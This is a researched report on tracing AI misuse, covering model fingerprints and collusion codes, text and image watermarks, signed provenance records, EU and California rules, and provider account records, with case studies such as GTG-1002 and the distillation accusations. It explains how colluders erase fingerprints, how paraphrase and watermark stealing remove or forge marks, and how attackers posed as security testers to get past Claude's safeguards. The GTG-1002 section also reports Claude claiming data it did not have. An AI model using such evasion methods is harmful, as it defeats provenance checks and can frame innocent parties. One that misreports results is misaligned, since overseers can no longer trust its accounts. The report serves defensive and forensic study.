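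The scheme's greater weakness is that an opponent can deliberately avoid detection. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten published schemes and completely defeated eight, including this one, while keeping the models useful. Failing to find a mark in a hosted model is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't a leaked copy.

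### When recipients pool their copies

Recipients who cooperate can do something that no single recipient can: compare their copies. Any difference between them is probably part of a mark.

Suppose Alice's number is 3 and Bob's is 5, which in nine bits are 000000011 and 000000101. Their copies differ in two places, and Alice and Bob can choose either version at each. If they choose a 1 at both, they get 000000111, which is 7, the number of an innocent recipient. The developer would find a clear mark and accuse that recipient.

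The defence assumes that Alice and Bob will leave a mark alone where their copies agree, because they don't know it is there. Researchers call this the marking assumption. If the developer uses many more marks than it needs to number the copies, any small group will share some of them by chance, and those will still point to the group.

In the scheme by Nasery and colleagues, the developer puts each of 2,048 questions into each copy with a probability of 24.3%, so a copy contains about 500. Three colluders will have about 29 questions in common on average. If they run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, they will still give the secret answers to those 29. An innocent recipient's copy would contain only about seven of them. In simulated attacks with 2,048 recipients, the scheme identified one of three colluders almost every time once the pool had more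 than 2,048 questions.

Larger groups of colluders are much harder to trace. The number of questions that the theory requires grows in proportion to 2<sup>*K*</sup>*K*<sup>*K*+1</sup> for *K* colluders, so four colluders require about 25 times as many questions as three. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely because running *K* copies costs *K* times as much, but that argument doesn't apply to colluders who merge their copies into one model.

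### Tardos codes

In 2003 Gábor Tardos published a code that works whatever rule the colluders use to choose between their versions, as long as the marking assumption holds. For each position, the developer secretly picks a probability, and each recipient's copy gets a 1 there with that probability. At some positions nearly every copy has a 1, and at others hardly any do.

When a copy leaks, the developer gives every recipient a score at every position. In the version used by Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *BlackCATT*, the score depends on *p*, the probability of the symbol found in the leaked copy:

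- a recipient with the same symbol gets +√((1 − *p*) / *p*)
- a recipient with a different symbol gets −√(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If *p* is 10%, a match adds 3 points and a mismatch subtracts a third of a point. If *p* is 90%, a match adds only a third, because sharing a common symbol is weak evidence. An innocent recipient's score averages zero in both cases, because 10% of 3 equals 90% of one third. The colluders' combined score tends to rise, because every symbol in the leaked copy came from one of them. The developer accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

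Tardos's code guarantees a low risk of false accusation if it is long enough. To catch at least one member of a group of up to *c* colluders, with a probability of at most *ε* of accusing a given innocent recipient, it needs

100*c*²⌈ln(1 / *ε*)⌉ marks

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For three colluders and a one-in-a-million risk, ln(1,000,000) is 13.8, which rounds up to 14, and the code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 marks. That is 1,400 times as many as the nine bits that would do if nobody cooperated. Six colluders would require 50,400.

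The one-in-a-million risk applies to each innocent recipient separately. With 500 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient could be as high as one in 2,000. *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013) bases the number of marks on this overall risk, replacing ln(1/*ε*) with ln(*n*/*ε*) for *n* recipients. Keeping the overall risk to one in a million would take 18,900 marks.

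Later codes need fewer marks. *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* reduces the constant from 100 to about 39.5 for large groups. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (2011) reports that a better scoring rule brings it close to 9.87 as groups grow. For ten colluders and the same risk to each innocent recipient, that would mean roughly 14,000 marks instead of 140,000. However, Tardos also proved that the required length of any such code grows at least as fast as *c*².

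### How the codes work in real models

The proof assumes that marks are symbols and that colluders can only choose between them. This doesn't always hold for neural networks. If colluders average the weights of two models, the resulting model may answer a secret question differently from both originals.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers, which are much smaller than leading language models. Twenty organisations trained a classifier together, and each received a marked copy. With ordinary marking, averaging two copies removed most of the marks and barely affected accuracy. The researchers then trained the copies so that an average of two would still give one of the two expected answers. They set the code's risk of false accusation at one in a million and used 250 secret images. The table shows how often they failed to identify any colluder when colluders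 averaged several copies and leaked the result at the end of training.

| Classifier | Two colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ten kinds of image | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, 100 kinds of image | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 simulated groups, which is enough to show that the method usually works against two colluders but too few to confirm a one-in-a-million risk of false accusation. The researchers also found that a different code setting, recommended in earlier work, sometimes led them to accuse innocent participants.

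Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of marked copies of language models and used the subtraction method to trace which copies had been combined. The next table gives the largest group of colluders in which they identified every member in every trial.

| Length of codeword (four values per symbol) | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 symbols | 5 | 2 | none |
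| 16 symbols | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 symbols | 64 | 16 | 8 |

A developer can identify five colluders among 10,000 recipients with only 16 symbols, despite the apparent conflict with Tardos's arithmetic, because averaging the colluders' copies leaves evidence of which symbols they had. If three of the five have the same symbol at some position, the average contains that symbol's weight change at three fifths of its normal strength. The developer can measure these proportions and work out which group of recipients would produce them. *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting* (2025) uses the same property of averages to design codes that identify all the colluders.

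Colluders could combine their copies differently, such as by taking some layers from one copy and some from another. The code by Liu and colleagues assigns symbols using Tardos's method, but 16 symbols are far too few for his guarantee to hold, so their results provide little evidence about such attacks. However, their method does not identify anyone when several groups would fit the evidence equally well.

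Developers could also try to prevent collusion instead of tracing it. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that people who merge their copies of an image generator can easily produce a model whose mark doesn't reliably match any of theirs. It proposes building the copies so that a merged model doesn't work properly. This would remove the benefit of merging, but a recipient could still leak a single unmerged copy.

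### Who is behind a marked copy

Even a perfect mark identifies only which copy leaked. The mark would be the same whether the recipient published the model or a hacker stole it from the recipient's servers, so it isn't evidence for either explanation over the other (its likelihood ratio is 1).

Liu and colleagues present their scheme as a way to hold the responsible recipient to account, but they assume that an adversary may obtain a copy illicitly, for example through a weakness in the supply chain. A match would justify asking a customer to preserve its audit logs and explain who had access, but not concluding that the customer leaked the model. The customer may still have broken a promise to keep the model safe.

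The recipient may also be a large organisation where many people have access to the model. Even if Mistral's mark identified a customer, Mistral would still have needed other evidence to find the employee. A security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thought that thousands of people across the 40 approved companies had probably been able to use Mythos. A developer could narrow the search by giving each department its own marked copy, but only if the departments kept their copies separate.

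A recipient could also reply that the developer made the incriminating copy itself. In the scheme by Liu and colleagues, the developer keeps the original model, the weight changes and the list of codewords, so anyone with access to all three could produce any customer's copy in seconds. An intruder or a dishonest employee could do this to frame a customer. A court might want to know how the developer protected those files, and whether it had recorded the customer's codeword before the leak.

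Marking the copies given to outsiders does not help trace a leak of the developer's own master copy, which has no recipient's mark. Liu and colleagues assume that this unmarked original stays secret. A leaked copy without a mark would suggest an internal source, but only weakly, since the thief might have removed the mark.

A developer could extend the technique by marking the copy it sends to each data centre, which would at least show which data centre a leak came from. Models still in training are harder to mark because their weights keep changing, and Liu and colleagues train their marks for one fixed set of weights. If numbat is a genuine copy taken during training, its files probably contain no recipient's mark, so Anthropic would have to trace the leak through its records of who had access to its training systems.

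## Watermarks and signed records in AI output

Investigators often have only a model's output, such as a propaganda article or a fake photograph, and not the model itself. Two techniques can connect such output to a company's models. A watermark is a hidden statistical or embedded signal in the output that a detector can find. A signed record is a note attached to a file, stating its origin. As companies use them today, neither identifies the person who asked for the output.

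### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to bias these picks so that a detector can later recognise them. Much of the later research starts from their scheme, which works as follows:

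1. The software turns the previous token into a seed, a starting value for a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured ("green") list, containing a share *γ* of all tokens, and a "red" list containing the rest.
3. The software adds a constant *δ* to the model's score for every favoured token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If *δ* is 2, the odds of picking a favoured token rather than a red one rise about sevenfold.
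4. The model picks the next token, and the software repeats the process with a new list.

The boost often determines which word the model picks when several would fit, but it makes almost no difference when only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", because that word's score is so far ahead.

The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the favoured list at each position and counts how many of the text's tokens are on it. A writer who knows nothing about the lists will hit them about a share *γ* of the time. For a text of *T* tokens, *g* of them favoured, the detector calculates

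*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The top of the fraction is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose that *γ* is 0.25 and a text of 200 tokens contains 80 favoured ones. Chance alone would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so *z* is 30 divided by 6.1, or 4.9. By an exact calculation, a detector with its threshold at this score should raise about 22 false alarms in ten million unmarked texts. The usual approximation, based on the normal curve, gives only about 5, because the curve is inaccurate so far from the average. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem by using an exact test. To make that test valid, its method determines separately for each token in the vocabulary whether it is favoured, instead of fixing the size of the list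 in advance.

Text length matters a great deal. In this table, the share of favoured tokens is always 40%, and the last column uses the exact calculation.

| Tokens in the text | Favoured tokens | *z* | Chance of this many or more in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 1.7 | 1 in 14 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.4 | 1 in 72 |
| 100 | 40 | 3.5 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 200 | 80 | 4.9 | 1 in 450,000 |
| 400 | 160 | 6.9 | 1 in 30 billion |

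Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on a small language model writing in the style of news articles, with half the vocabulary favoured and *δ* set to 2. With a threshold of *z* = 4, which in theory gives about three false alarms in 100,000 unmarked texts, they detected 98.4% of marked texts of 200 tokens. In the texts they missed, the model was typically reproducing memorised text. They also noticed that repetition in human writing can trigger a false alarm. If "Obama" is on the favoured list after "Barack", an article that repeats the name many times will score too high, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

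### SynthID and the marks now in use

The most widely used watermarks belong to SynthID, a family of methods from Google DeepMind. The version for text, SynthID-Text, runs a tournament between candidate words at each step, and a secret key and the preceding few words determine the winner. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves look random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise their source. Anthropic traces this approach to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, so it is closely related to the 2023 scheme but not directly derived from it.

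Google has used SynthID to mark text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Other versions hide a signal in image pixels, video frames or audio waveforms. OpenAI and Nvidia also use SynthID, and Google counts more than 180 billion marked items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public website for checking whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools.

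Anthropic started marking text from new Claude models in August 2026, using a version of SynthID-Text, and has since added older models. It marks text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI uses its own system, textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI marks text for eligible users in the EU, while API customers elsewhere can opt in. Someone running a propaganda campaign from outside the EU would therefore get unmarked text from ChatGPT by default.

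Each detector recognises only its own company's key. An investigator with a text of unknown origin may therefore have to try several detectors, which raises the risk of a false match, just as testing a model against many possible ancestors does. Anthropic also limits access to its text detector, mainly to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news organisations and independent researchers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

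Without the key, it is hard to tell even whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out whether Claude has one by studying its answers. He started from a published test that asks a model to copy a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the preferred word depend on the number. Ten versions of the test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says that model is marked.

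Experiments on an open-weight model revealed one possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves a word unmarked if the few words before it have already appeared in the same order. If the software also counts the user's prompt as earlier text, copying the number from the prompt turns off the watermark in the text being tested. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to show whether Claude works like this.

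A redesigned test was more promising but still inconclusive. Fable's probability of choosing the preferred word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some numbers than others, and an open-weight model without a watermark showed a variation of 59 points. After Anthropic watermarked the two Claude models, one of them showed a shift like Fable's. This makes a watermark the more likely explanation, but such evidence is far weaker than a check by the provider using the key.

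### Naming a model and naming a user

These watermarks can show only that a particular company's model was probably involved. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) calls the Kirchenbauer scheme "zero-bit" because the mark contains no message beyond its presence. According to Anthropic, nothing in Claude's watermark or its key could identify a person, an organisation or a conversation.

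A company could build a watermark that identifies users, for example by giving each customer a different key and recording who has which key. To trace a text, the company would test it against every key, which increases the chance of a false match. With a million customers, the 200-token text in the example above would match the keys of about two innocent customers on average. Keeping the overall risk of a false match to one in a million would require a false-match rate of one in a trillion for each key. At the same 40% share of favoured tokens, that takes a text of about 460 tokens.

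The company could also use a single key and hide the customer's number in the text. Twenty bits are enough for a million customers. The software would assign some token positions to each bit, favouring the green list there to record a 1 and the red list to record a 0. A text of 200 tokens gives ten tokens for each bit. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' marked texts had about 80% of their tokens on the favoured list. Even with a mark that strong, the detector would misread at least one of the 20 bits about a third of the time, and one wrong bit could point to another customer. Error-correcting codes would help, but they need more text.

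Both designs would identify an account, which could be stolen or registered under a false name. They would also make every customer's published writing traceable, including that of people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A company that stores its models' answers can search them for a suspicious text without adding anything to the text.

### Signed records

Images and other files can also carry signed records. The main standard for them comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that calls these records Content Credentials. Some camera manufacturers and photo-editing programs use the standard too.

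When an AI model produces an image, the provider's software records where the image came from and how it was made. It then calculates a digital signature from the record and the image, using a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the image or the record. A forger would have to steal the private key or persuade its holder to sign something false.

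A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a statistical watermark, and the signed record can include details such as the editing history. But the record may not name a person. Anthropic puts no identifying information in its credentials, and OpenAI says its public checking tool doesn't identify who created the content.

Signed records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that screenshots, resizing, format changes, uploads and downloads can remove or break them. A person who wants to hide an image's origin can delete the record. Many images never had one, including those from open-weight models whose makers or users don't add it. An investigator would expect most genuine photographs and most disguised fakes to lack a record, so a missing record is almost no help in telling them apart.

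OpenAI uses both SynthID watermarks and signed C2PA records because the record holds more information, but the watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the record. If the company's tool finds neither, it doesn't report that the image came from somewhere else.

### How text loses its mark

Editing a text can weaken its watermark, and a complete rewrite removes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a text of 1,000 tokens, all on the favoured list, and an opponent who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens as harmfully as possible. Each change can reduce the number of favoured tokens by two, because it also alters the list for the next token. That still leaves 600 favoured tokens where chance would produce 500, which gives a *z*-score of 6.3.

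OpenAI's figures for its own system are much less encouraging. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of marked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% when a quarter of the words change. These passages are shorter than the one in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' calculation, and text from a working chatbot won't have every token on a favoured list. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

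These rates limit what a match can prove. If one in 100 suspicious articles came from a marked model, about 45% of matches would be correct. For edited articles, only about 15% would be correct, assuming the same false positive rate.

The absence of a mark is also weak evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an article came from a model with OpenAI's watermark. If the detector finds no watermark, that estimate should fall to about 17%, or only to about 46% if someone may have changed a quarter of the words.

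Paraphrasing and translation can damage a watermark more than light editing does because they replace most or all of the words. An operator could have a watermarked model draft an article and a model without a watermark rewrite it. Translation can also add a watermark. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries Claude's watermark even if a person wrote the original.

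Short texts contain too few word choices for reliable watermark detection. In an example from Every, only eight words in a 55-word paragraph could easily have been different, and seven of those match the key. If each word had an even chance of matching, unmarked text would do at least that well about 3.5% of the time. This seriously limits the use of watermarks against influence campaigns, which rely heavily on short posts. An investigator could combine many posts from one account to get a longer sample, provided the model had watermarked them.

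Predictable text also leaves little room for a watermark. There is only one correct way to finish "2 + 2 =", and a program may stop working if the model picks a different symbol. Comments and names can vary more, but an attacker can delete or change them. Watermarks are therefore unlikely to help much in tracing malicious code.

Customers may sometimes remove the mark without editing the text. Anthropic warns that six of its older models may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are.

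### Models whose users control the software

The schemes described so far add the watermark as the model generates text. Someone running an open-weight model controls the generation software and can switch the watermark off, usually without changing the weights.

Developers could instead try to build the watermark into the model's weights, so that the model produces marked text without separate software. This differs from marking a copy of the model to trace a leak, because the signal has to appear in whatever the model writes. Desyatirikov cites 2024 research by Gu and colleagues in which models learned a watermark through distillation.

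In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) counts users' ability to fine-tune open-weight models as an additional challenge for marking. Fine-tuning on unmarked text would probably weaken a learned watermark, and a user who wanted to escape detection could keep fine-tuning until the watermark disappeared. Such a watermark might still catch users who don't know about it or don't care.

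Watermarks also complicate attribution when one model can learn them from another. If a developer distils a model from Claude's watermarked answers, the new model might reproduce some of the watermark. That could help Anthropic show that distillation took place, but a detector might attribute the new model's output to Claude.

### Forged marks

The *z*-test's false positive rate, like others, doesn't account for deliberate attempts to frame someone, because the test assumes that the author of an unmarked text knew nothing about the favoured lists.

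An attacker can forge watermarked text simply by editing a genuine sample. They ask a watermarked model for a long, harmless article and change a few sentences into threats or lies. The detector still finds the watermark because most of the tokens stay the same and the watermark can survive editing. Puccetti warns that third parties could use this method to attribute malicious content to a provider.

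An opponent may also be able to learn the mark itself. With enough answers from a marked model, they can estimate which words the key makes more likely in which contexts, then write new text that follows the same pattern. Researchers call this watermark stealing. It could let an opponent put one company's mark on text from another company's model, much as Olympic Destroyer's developers copied a Lazarus header into their malware.

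Signed records have the opposite weakness, since they are hard to forge but easy to remove. Puccetti finds that using both together doesn't solve the problem, because an opponent can delete the signed record and then edit the watermarked text. A provider that stored its model's answers could defend itself by checking whether they include the altered passages. Without such a check, a detected watermark supports the claim that a company's model produced some of the wording, but doesn't show that it produced the sentence that caused the harm.

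### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a form that machines can read and detect. The marking must be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable as far as is technically feasible. Puccetti concludes that no single technique meets all these requirements, and that none can be interoperable unless providers agree on a common approach. Among other measures, he proposes a central service that would check a text for signed records and then send it to each participating company's detector.

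The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives the same date. Both groups of systems now have to comply.

About 190 organisations had signed an accompanying code of practice by the end of July, according to Anthropic. United Nations University reports that the code exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens, which would cover most social media posts. Article 50(2) also exempts AI used in an assistive role. Puccetti notes that the law doesn't define "assistive", though it might include correcting the grammar of something a person wrote.

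California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the content with the company's name, the system's name, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

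Neither law requires a mark that identifies the user. The EU rule requires the mark to show only whether AI generated or altered the content, and Puccetti places marks that carry longer messages outside its scope. California's identifier is assigned to the piece of content, and the Act forbids the public detection tool from revealing personal information found in it. But a provider that stores the same identifier with its account records could use it to find the customer.

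## What providers' records can show

A provider's records can identify the account that used a hosted model, which today's watermarks can't do. Companies keep some of these records to bill customers and others to detect abuse. The table lists the most useful kinds. A tool call is a model's request to run a command or use another program.

| Record | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
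| Account details | A name, email address or phone number | The user may have invented or stolen them |
| Payment | A cardholder, or several accounts that use one card | Criminals pay with stolen or disposable cards |
| Internet address | A network and a rough location | A VPN or proxy shows its own address instead |
| Times of requests | Working hours, or many accounts acting in step | Agents can work around the clock |
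| Prompts and files | Aims, targets, language, sometimes an employer | Users lie to get past a model's safeguards |
| Tool calls | The commands an agent ran and the systems it contacted | Another company's model may have done the rest |

### From one account to a known group

An investigation may begin with one suspicious account. Analysts then look for others that the same people control. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing connected one set of accounts. A shared payment card is better evidence than a shared VPN address, which thousands of strangers may use.

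Analysts also try to connect the accounts with events outside the provider's servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a hacker who used Gemini to look for specific email addresses and login details. Soon afterwards, Google saw a phishing campaign aimed at all of those accounts. An unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to choose the same targets, so this is strong evidence that one operator was behind both. Google still doesn't know who the operator is and refers to them as UNC6418.

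Sometimes the operator matches a group that other investigators already track. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a spying operation against Ukrainian and European officials by a group it calls GTG-20006 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). One operator was a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz". The group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July from its own investigation. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. This caution is appropriate because another Russian group could have similar targets and methods.

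Records can also identify individuals while leaving their sponsor unclear. Anthropic traced another operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group scouted foreign governments' networks and collected material of interest to a state intelligence service, but Anthropic says the group's hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't name a sponsor. This reverses Mandiant's APT1 case, where the evidence was strongest for the organisation and weakest for the individuals.

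### GTG-1002: a detailed account with little evidence of who did it

The best-known attribution by an AI provider appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), which describes attacks on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The attackers chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. To get past Claude's safeguards, they told it they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Claude scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human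 spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified victims. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated from the volume and speed of the requests that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic was well placed to estimate this because it could see requests concerning all the targets, whereas each victim could see only its own network.

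The report is much less informative about who the attackers were. It states that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* adds that Anthropic had high confidence in this. But the report doesn't explain why Anthropic believes it. It contains no internet addresses, account details, malware samples or names of victims. The attackers mostly used freely available hacking tools. Anthropic found signs that they passed their access to other teams, which would suit a state contractor, but criminals also sell access to hacked networks.

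Just Security argues that the campaign fits China's many state-linked hacking businesses, which break into organisations in bulk and sell what they find. It also says that Russian criminals, North Korean thieves or Iranian hackers could run similar campaigns, so the fit is weak evidence of who was responsible.

Much of the criticism concerned matters other than the claim about China. Some researchers doubted that the attacks had been very effective, because Claude had claimed to have data and passwords that it didn't have. Anthropic had acknowledged this problem in its report. Other critics wanted sample prompts and technical details that defenders could use. Just Security replied that the techniques would improve, and that Anthropic's openness would help companies prevent similar incidents.

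Anthropic may have had good evidence in its account records, and publishing it could have taught the attackers what to avoid. But outsiders can judge the attribution only by Anthropic's reputation. In September 2026, Anthropic called the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The wording may just be loose, but it is less certain than the original report's, and Anthropic doesn't explain the change.

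### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 matches. Two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to spread from one machine to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

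The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, the help Claude gave and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

The study is most useful to investigators as a warning about what they can't infer from technique. A typical account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score with 30, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in risk scores. Anthropic later concluded that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation."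 The 2025 report described GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but a small criminal group with a good set of agents can now look like that too, so the description is weaker evidence of who was behind the operation.

Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to identify techniques, so the sample doesn't represent all misuse of Claude. They also treated each account as one actor, although one person can run several accounts. Because they studied only banned accounts, their results can't show how often Anthropic bans innocent customers.

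### Accusations of distillation

Training a model on another model's answers takes many requests, so it should leave plenty of records. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers to get around this.

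Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. It used request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text. Anthropic traced requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and found that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. It also saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

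The staff identifications would be strong evidence, but Anthropic didn't publish the metadata. The switch to a new model is much weaker evidence, because many customers want the latest one. Anthropic says other companies had seen the same actors in some cases. Just Security reports that OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

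In a June letter to US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In its September report, Anthropic gave far higher figures for Alibaba and accused six other companies, including SenseTime. The table shows the five companies for which Anthropic counted exchanges.

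| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one group, plus a second group |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten of those days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

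These figures measure traffic, not how much Claude contributed to the companies' models, and some of the traffic came from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same.

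The dispute became political in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that "we have information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts complained about the lack of evidence, and that some pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. It also quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who noted that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days deserved a world record.

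Xian's reply is a good argument that Moonshot didn't build K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out some use of Fable in the last stage of training, or heavier use of older Claude models before that. In September, three US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) repeated the claim about Fable in a joint advisory. But Anthropic reported the same month that Moonshot mostly used Opus, an older line of Claude models. The only campaign against Fable in its report was by Zhipu, which gave up.

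The agencies' document also wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the document for details.

None of the three accused companies had responded to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that the allegations were meant to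 hold back Chinese technology. After the accusation about K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

Distillation is common, but that doesn't refute the specific claims about fake accounts and forwarded requests. Those claims are detailed enough that the companies could rebut them with their own records. The companies' silence is only weak evidence of guilt, since they may have legal reasons not to comment. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February post it used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. On this evidence, at least some of the companies probably did carry out large-scale distillation, but confirming Anthropic's figures would require an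 independent examination of the logs.

Google Threat Intelligence Group has seen private companies and researchers all over the world try to extract Gemini's abilities, so a distillation attempt does not by itself point to China.

### Storm-2139: from stolen credentials to named defendants

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how a provider can trace misuse of its service to named people. Members of the group found login credentials that customers had accidentally made public, and used them to get into services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. According to SecurityWeek, they then altered the services and sold access, along with instructions for making forbidden content. Buyers often made fake sexual images of celebrities.

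The account records would have pointed first to the customers whose credentials the group had stolen. Microsoft filed a sealed lawsuit in December 2024 against ten people it could not yet name, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft seized a website the group used, and the court made the case public in January 2025.

The seizure and publicity produced a new kind of evidence. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that members of the group turned on one another, and that some suspected members emailed Microsoft to blame others. In February, Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) identifies one by name and online alias, "Fiz".

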